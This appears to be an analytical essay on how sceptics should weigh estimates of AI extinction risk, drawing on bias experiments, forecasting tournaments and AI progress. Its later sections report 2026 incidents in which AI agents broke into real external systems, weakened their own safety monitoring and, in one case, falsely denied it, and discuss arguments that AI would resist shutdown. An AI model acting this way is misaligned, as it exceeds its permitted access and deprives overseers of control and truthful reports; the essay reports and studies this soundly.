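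More than 60 percent of the participants gave weight to both carts, as Bayes' rule requires. About 17 percent reasoned as if the ball had come from whichever cart fitted it better. The extra payment raised the stated probability of urn X by 8.4 percentage points among those who picked one cart and by 0.5 points among those who averaged. Qiao notes that other experiments on wishful thinking have had mixed results, and some found none. The experiment also gave participants the correct odds for each cart, whereas someone who averages over possible errors has to choose the weights. Those weights can be as biased as a single choice, so they also need to be set in advance.

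### The sceptic's own model

A model that discounts other estimates can itself be wrong. titotal acknowledged that nobody can check the simulation of 100 threats against true probabilities of extinction, and suspected that its power law was the most likely mistake. titotal asks readers who distrust the simulation because it cannot be checked to be just as sceptical of estimates of existential risk. This is fair, but it also means that someone who rejects Ord's estimate because no data support it cannot then rely on the factor of 50,000.

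Suppose a reader is 90 percent confident in titotal's model, which turned an estimate of 10 percent into a mean of one in 32,000. The reader gives the remaining 10 percent to the bell-curve prior with an error of one factor of ten, which gave 0.4 percent. The average is:

0.9 × 0.00003 + 0.1 × 0.004 ≈ 0.0004

This is about 13 times the figure from titotal's model alone. A reader who leaves out the second model treats the simulation as certain.

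titotal suggested a partial test, which is to ask a research group to rank the dangers in some similar field where the true probabilities are known, and see whether the top estimates are too high. A good result would not settle the matter for extinction, but it would give the sceptic's model some evidence of its own.

Standards for arguments should also apply to both sides. Thorstad declines to answer claims that nobody has defended in academic work. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found hardly any scholarly publications that make a rigorous, systematic case against existential risk from AI, though it names a 2022 paper by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon as an exception. If a lack of academic defence is a reason to ignore a claim, it was also a reason at that time to ignore much of the popular case for dismissing the danger.

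People have trouble noticing when they exempt their own claims from a discount. In *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (2018), Ditto, Liu and colleagues asked 951 American visitors to a website how well the word "biased" described the average Democrat and the average Republican. Members of each party thought the other was substantially more biased. The Association for Psychological Science's *Bias Is Blind* quotes the researchers' suggestion that people may recognise bias in others better than in themselves.

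### Experiments on motivated scepticism

Psychologists use the term "motivated scepticism" for the habit of examining unwelcome claims more severely than welcome ones. To test for it, they show people two pieces of evidence that are as alike as possible except for the conclusion. In a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty descriptions of studies on whether it deters murder. Each group found the studies that supported its view more convincing.

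Ditto and colleagues combined 51 experiments of this type on American politics, with more than 18,000 participants. The correlation between how well evidence suited participants' politics and how favourably they judged it was 0.245, which accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in their judgements. The bias was therefore modest on average, and it was similar among liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255). No comparable set of experiments covers existential risk, so the result does not measure the bias among people who argue about AI.

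People also examine arguments more closely when they disagree with them. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, asked 54 students to judge 14 short arguments, one on each side of seven issues. They told the students to rate only how well the conclusion followed from the premise, whether or not they agreed with it. On five of the issues, students with firm views rated the arguments they disagreed with about half as strong as those they agreed with, and spent significantly longer reading them. They also raised more objections to them. The other two issues showed no significant difference.

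Edwards and Smith thought it could be partly rational to scrutinise arguments for unlikely conclusions more closely, because searching for mistakes takes effort and these arguments are more likely to contain them. By the same reasoning, someone with a low prior for extinction should look hardest at arguments for a high risk. But the students in the study often repeated one objection in different words, and Edwards and Smith saw no justification for counting it as several.

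Assessors also risk using the prior twice, first to judge the argument and then to judge its conclusion. Suppose a threat has a prior probability of 1 percent, and a study of it is equally likely to be perfectly reliable or no better than a coin toss. The study reports that the threat is real. It would report this 75 percent of the time if the threat were real and 25 percent of the time if not, so the likelihood ratio is 3 and the threat's probability rises to 2.9 percent.

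The surprising report also lowers the probability that the study is reliable, from 50 percent to about 2 percent. A sceptic who recalculates from the original 1 percent with this new figure counts the low prior twice, because the prior was already used to get the 2 percent. The likelihood ratio would fall to 1.04, so the study would have almost no effect and the probability of the threat would stay at about 1 percent.

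Knowledge does not protect people from bias. Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, ran two experiments with 262 students on gun control and affirmative action. They told the students to be even-handed and to expect to explain the issue to others. When students could choose which arguments to read, the ones who knew most about politics chose 70 to 75 percent of them from groups they agreed with. They also tended to rate arguments for their own side as stronger, while the least knowledgeable third mostly showed little or no such effect. After reading equal numbers of arguments for and against, the most knowledgeable students held more extreme views than before.

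Taber and Lodge suggest that informed people are better at finding objections. They also note that earlier attempts to measure this increase in extremity had largely failed, so the increase is less certain than the biased ratings. Their participants were all students on introductory politics courses, who knew much less about gun control than a specialist knows about AI. But according to *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), Jonathan Koehler found that scientists also considered a study's result when judging its quality, in research that included members of both parapsychological and sceptical organisations.

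Motivated scepticism can also improve reasoning. Dawson, Gilovich and Regan (2002), in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, write that people ask "Can I believe this?" about a welcome claim and "Must I believe this?" about an unwelcome one. They gave 44 students a questionnaire about how emotional they were, and then a made-up hypothesis that everyone with a high score, or everyone with a low one, dies early. Each student saw four cards, with a person's emotional type on one side and an early or late death on the other. The students had to choose the two cards that could disprove the hypothesis.

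The right choice is the card showing the emotional type in question and the card showing a late death, but most people overlook the second. Among students whose own type was supposed to die early, 46 percent chose correctly, compared with 10 percent of the others. The sample was small, but the difference was large, and it suggests that the other students accepted the hypothesis too easily, not that the threatened students reasoned badly. People can therefore correct the imbalance by testing claims they like as strictly as they already test claims they dislike.

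### Fixing the rules in advance

*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) compared two instructions in an experiment with death-penalty studies. Telling people to be fair and unbiased did little. The other instruction worked better: it had them ask, at each step, whether they would have judged the same study the same way if its results had favoured the other side. Mind Hacks' *How to overcome bias* (2017) describes the experiment as comparing the effect of motivating people to be fair with that of giving them a better method.

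Someone discounting estimates of existential risk can build this question into a short procedure:

1. Define the claim, including the period and whether it covers only extinction, and set a prior for the total risk before dividing it into scenarios.
2. Define a few classes of evidence and give each an estimate error. For example, the error might be half a factor of ten for a partly tested model and two factors of ten for an untested argument.
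3. Assign the evidence to a class before seeing the estimate, or ask someone else to do so.
4. Record the prior, the class, the reasons for both, and any discount that the estimate already includes.
5. Apply the same rules to the proposed remedy, to arguments for safety, and to at least one claim that you would like to be true.

The third step is modelled on blind experiments, in which researchers do not know which samples received the treatment. Drug Discovery and Development's *Scientists Exaggerate Results Without Blind Trials, Study Claims* (2015) reports that non-blind experiments produced results 27 percent stronger than blind ones. An assessor can usually tell that an argument concerns AI and whether it supports a higher or lower estimate of the risk, but does not need to know whether that estimate is 10 percent or one in a million.

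The next table applies one set of errors to an alarming estimate and a reassuring one, using the prior from the worked example. The errors for the four classes are illustrative.

| Class of evidence | Error, in factors of ten | Estimate of 10% becomes | Estimate of 1 in a billion becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts and tested theory | 0.12 | 9.1% | 1 in 850 million |
| Partly tested model | 0.5 | 2.7% | 1 in 93 million |
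| Argument with some tested steps | 1 | 0.4% | 1 in 2.7 million |
| Untested argument | 2 | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 76,000 |

Someone who records these rules and then finds that one result looks absurd can reasonably change the rules, but the change has to apply to the whole row. A sceptic who thinks one in 76,000 is far too high for a technology with an untested safety argument can lower the error for that class to one factor of ten, but must then accept 0.4 percent for the untested argument that AI will end humanity.

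## How sceptical estimates have fared since

Humanity's survival since 2022 is very weak evidence about whether the sceptics were right about extinction. Someone who in 2022 put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 10 percent, spread evenly over the period, should have been about 99.5 percent sure that humanity would survive the first four years. Someone who put the risk at zero would have been certain of it, so humanity's survival to 2026 favours the zero estimate by a likelihood ratio of only 1.005.

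People can learn more by scoring forecasts of things that would probably come before a catastrophe, such as rapid progress in AI. Both sceptics and worried forecasters have made many such forecasts, and enough time has passed to check some.

### Scoring the 2022 tournament

Superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament rated the risk of extinction much lower than experts did. The tournament also included questions about the near future. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Four of these were about AI. Three concerned scores on standard tests of mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading comprehension (QuALITY), and the fourth concerned when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International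 Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| AI's score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| AI's score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. They had expected the gold medal in 2035 and the experts in 2030.

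The last column gives a likelihood ratio, which shows how strongly each result favours the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters'. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, but this assumes the results were independent. The same improvements in language models drove all four, so the true combined ratio is probably much closer to the ratio for a single question.

The superforecasters did better on climate technology, where both groups overestimated progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. A general expectation of slow change therefore made forecasts more accurate for climate technology but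 less accurate for AI.

The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, but individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Someone who always predicts that nothing dramatic will happen scores well in every year without a disaster, so a good score on such questions is weak evidence that disasters are rare.

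Taking the median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation but could not remove the shared tendency to underestimate AI. The institute also found almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks.

### Faster progress and shorter timelines

AI has continued to improve quickly since the olympiad result. When Phan and colleagues introduced *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a test of reasoning across many disciplines, the best model scored 8 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 74.2 percent with tools.

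Expert forecasts of AI progress in mathematics have also been too slow. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, reported that the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize. About a year later, a mathematician at Anthropic working with the company's AI solved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).

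The same panel answered new questions in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, while costing no more than five times as much as the person. The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median is 2047.

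In mid-2025 and again in 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters estimated AI's impact by 2040 on a scale where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, a larger increase than the experts', which rose from 7.86 to 8.06. People seem to have responded to AI's actual progress when forecasting its impact, although months of argument in the 2022 tournament had hardly changed anyone's mind about existential risk.

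Even the new forecasts may underestimate the pace of AI progress. The panel predicted the longest software task that AI would complete with 80 percent success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey began, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. Before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR reported a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Superforecasters expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028 and experts by 2030, although in 2022 superforecasters had been more sceptical than experts about AI progress.

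### Why forecasters disagree about AI risk

In April and May 2023, the institute tried to find out what would change people's minds. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. Participants had eight weeks to read background material, debate online and talk in pairs on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

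A group of sceptics and a group concerned about AI risk debated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the political response to AI, not the debate. Misunderstanding was probably not the main reason the groups still disagreed, because each could summarise the other's arguments well.

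The participants and researchers also looked for "cruxes", events by 2030 that would change people's estimates of the risk. They came up with about 250 ideas and collected forecasts on the most promising ones. The table gives medians. The starting estimates were 0.1 percent for sceptics and 25 percent for the concerned group.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens |
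|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 20% | 0.12% | 10% | 20% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical way to make AI safe | 5% | 0.1% | 5% | 2% |
| Two major powers fight a declared war for a year | 2% | 0.2% | 11.5% | 40% |

Whether evaluators would find self-copying AI was the best question for bringing the groups together, but the answer was expected to close only 1.2 percentage points of a typical 22.7-point gap. A positive finding would raise the median sceptic's estimate tenfold, although most of the expected agreement would come from the concerned group becoming slightly less worried if evaluators found nothing. Mathematics would hardly change either group's estimate, so by the participants' own account the proofs of 2026 are little evidence about extinction.

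The sceptics could not have expected to change their minds much. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1 percent can give at most a 10 percent chance to later putting it at 1 percent or more, because a higher chance would make the average of their possible future estimates exceed their present one. In each group, one of the most informative cruxes was whether people the group already agreed with would change their minds.

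The groups were much closer about the distant future. The median sceptic gave a 30 percent chance that AI would cause extinction or another very bad outcome, such as the loss of half the population, within the next thousand years, and the median concerned participant gave 40 percent. They differed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median date of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. Much of the sceptics' confidence about this century therefore depends on their expectation that change will be slow. Evidence that AI is moving faster than they expected should raise their estimate of the risk by 2100, even if their long-run view stays the same.

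The sceptics also distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, one reader suggested that people worried about AI need longer arguments to explain why the future will differ from the past. Another agreed but replied that such arguments are usually wrong, and saw the failure to persuade people with a good forecasting record as a strong sign that the argument for AI risk was not good enough. The superforecasters' errors about AI progress weaken this point, though they do not show that the argument was sound.

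Better information about today's AI may not settle the dispute. Koçak and colleagues paired optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk from podcast interviews and found that 82 percent of the pairs contradicted each other, compared with 37 percent for arguments about jobs. The speakers mainly disagreed about what AI will be able to do and what would follow from it, and seldom about current facts.

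### Alarms that did not come true

Forecasters who worry about existential risk have made large errors too. According to *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, Yudkowsky predicted in 1999 that a nanotechnology catastrophe would happen between 2003 and 2015, and put the chance that nanotechnology would cause human extinction above 70 percent. "Grey goo" means hypothetical tiny robots that copy themselves until they have killed everyone.

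Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* quotes Yudkowsky's guess that transformative nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010. That part of the forecast was wrong, and it can be scored fairly because people could have lived to see it come true.

Garfinkel gives other examples. In 2001, Yudkowsky expected a small team at his institute to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers with little computing power creating an AI that could rewrite its own code and rapidly transform the world. Hanson put more weight on computing power and data, and developers have since needed enormous amounts of both.

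Garfinkel deliberately picked bad predictions, so these examples do not show how often Yudkowsky was wrong. Yudkowsky was only about 20 in 1999, and has since disowned everything he wrote before 2002. Garfinkel still thought AI risk deserved extremely serious attention, and warned readers not to defer to one person who had become almost certain of doom.

Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* compares Yudkowsky with Paul Ehrlich, who wrote *The Population Bomb* in 1968 and predicted that the end would come within 15 years. The world's population has since grown from 3.5 billion to more than eight billion, without the famines Ehrlich expected.

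A failed alarm mostly lowers trust in the reasoning behind it. Suppose a reader in 1999 gave an even chance that a forecaster's method was sound. If it was, the chance of advanced nanotechnology by 2010 was 70 percent, and if not, it was 5 percent. When the technology failed to arrive, the reader's trust in the method should have fallen to:

(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.24

A warning about AI based on the same method should then carry less weight, though a similar conclusion reached by a different method should keep all or nearly all of its weight.

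### From progress in AI to the risk of extinction

A sceptic can be badly wrong about how fast AI will improve and still be right that it will not kill everyone. Progress in AI should change an estimate of extinction risk only according to its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that progress if AI will cause extinction divided by its probability if AI will not.

Suppose someone starts with a prior of one in 10,000 that AI will cause extinction, which is odds of 1 to 9,999. They then find two independent pieces of evidence, each ten times as likely if the risk is real:

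1/9,999 × 10 × 10 = 100/9,999

Someone who starts at a probability of 0.01 percent and accepts two pieces of evidence that each multiply the odds by ten ends at about 1 percent. If the second piece largely repeats the first and only doubles the odds, the result is 0.2 percent. Someone who starts at 10 percent and accepts both tenfold increases ends at 92 percent.

Rising AI test scores probably have a likelihood ratio well below ten. A dangerous AI would have to be very capable, so if the risk is real, the chance of seeing rapid progress might be 90 percent. But AI could also improve rapidly while people keep control of it. If the chance of rapid progress is 60 percent when the risk is not real, the ratio is only 1.5, and a prior of one in 10,000 rises to about one in 6,700.

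A very surprising result can have a larger effect, though there is a limit. Take someone who shared the superforecasters' views in 2022, with a 0.38 percent chance of extinction from AI and a 2.3 percent chance of an olympiad gold medal by July 2025. The medal could raise their estimate to at most:

0.0038 / 0.023 ≈ 0.17

They would reach 17 percent only if they had been certain that an AI capable of ending humanity by 2100 would be preceded by a gold medal in 2025. They had no reason to think that, since AI could have improved slowly at first and become dangerous decades later.

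### The argument that AI will seek power

Evidence about what AI systems try to do can have a higher likelihood ratio than evidence about how clever they are. Many people who worry about advanced AI expect it to seek power because power helps with almost any goal. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, June 2026) argues that the leading defences of this idea do not show that AI would seek enough power to end human control permanently. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he does not rob banks, because he also cares about fairness and other people. An AI might likewise find power useful without being willing to sacrifice everything else for it.

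The mathematical version of the argument comes from Turner and colleagues. In their model, an agent moves between states that each carry a reward. Shutting down puts the agent in a state it can never leave, while staying on lets it reach many others. Staying on is the better choice under most arrangements of the rewards among the states. Turner and colleagues took this as a reason to expect most such agents to resist shutdown, and conjectured that they would also gather resources at the expense of others.

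Thorstad replied with a thought experiment in which designers replace the "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the same theorem implies that most agents will prefer to go there. Either designers have an easy way to make AI safe, or counting states is a poor guide to what a real agent will do. Thorstad favours the second answer, because developers train AI systems towards particular goals rather than assigning their rewards at random.

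He accepts that AI systems will have some goals that people do not want, but sees no good argument that this misalignment will become catastrophic. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether, if its only aim were to cure cancer quickly, it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, since a model can give the right answer and still behave badly during a long task.

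If Thorstad is right, people who relied on these arguments should lower their estimates. How far depends on what other reasons they have.

### The AI agent incidents of 2026

In 2026, several companies disclosed that AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, had done things they were not supposed to do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models broke into real external systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that they had ignored evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done.

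In October, OpenAI described two cases in which AI agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

A sceptic could say that such incidents are likely even if AI will never threaten humanity, because companies test new software carelessly and agents that work hard at a task will sometimes go too far. This is the mild misalignment that Thorstad expects, and nothing in the Anthropic cases suggests that the models wanted lasting power over people. A worried reader could answer that if AI were easy to control, leading companies would have stopped their agents from attacking strangers' computers or switching off their own monitoring. The table expresses these two views in purely illustrative numbers.

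| | Sceptic | Worried reader |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of such incidents if the extinction risk is real | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of such incidents if it is not | 60% | 20% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Estimate before the incidents | 1 in 10,000 | 10% |
| Estimate after the incidents | 1 in 6,700 | 33% |

The sceptic and the worried reader disagree about the ratio by a factor of three, but their priors differ by a factor of 1,000. If they swapped ratios, the sceptic's estimate would still be only about one in 2,200, and the worried reader's would be 14 percent.

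The worried reader and the sceptic can both test their likelihood ratios by asking what they would have concluded from a year without incidents. By the worried reader's figures, such a year would have been eight times as likely if the risk was not real as if it was, so that reader should have cut the estimate from 10 percent to 1.4 percent. A reader who would have stayed near 10 percent has chosen the ratio to fit what happened. The sceptic would have had to cut their estimate to about one in 40,000.

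Neither of them should treat every incident as independent evidence. By mid-October, OpenAI alone had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Applying the sceptic's ratio of 1.5 to each case would multiply the odds by more than 2,000 and raise a probability of one in 10,000 to 18 percent. But these agents came from one company and probably shared many of the same weaknesses, so each case after the first few adds little evidence.

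The median sceptic in the 2023 study said a tenfold increase would be justified if evaluators found that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory. The incidents that Anthropic and OpenAI described fall short of that, though some involved real break-ins and weakened monitoring. A sceptic who set that standard in 2023 can therefore keep a ratio well below ten for these incidents, but should accept the tenfold increase if evaluators report all three abilities.
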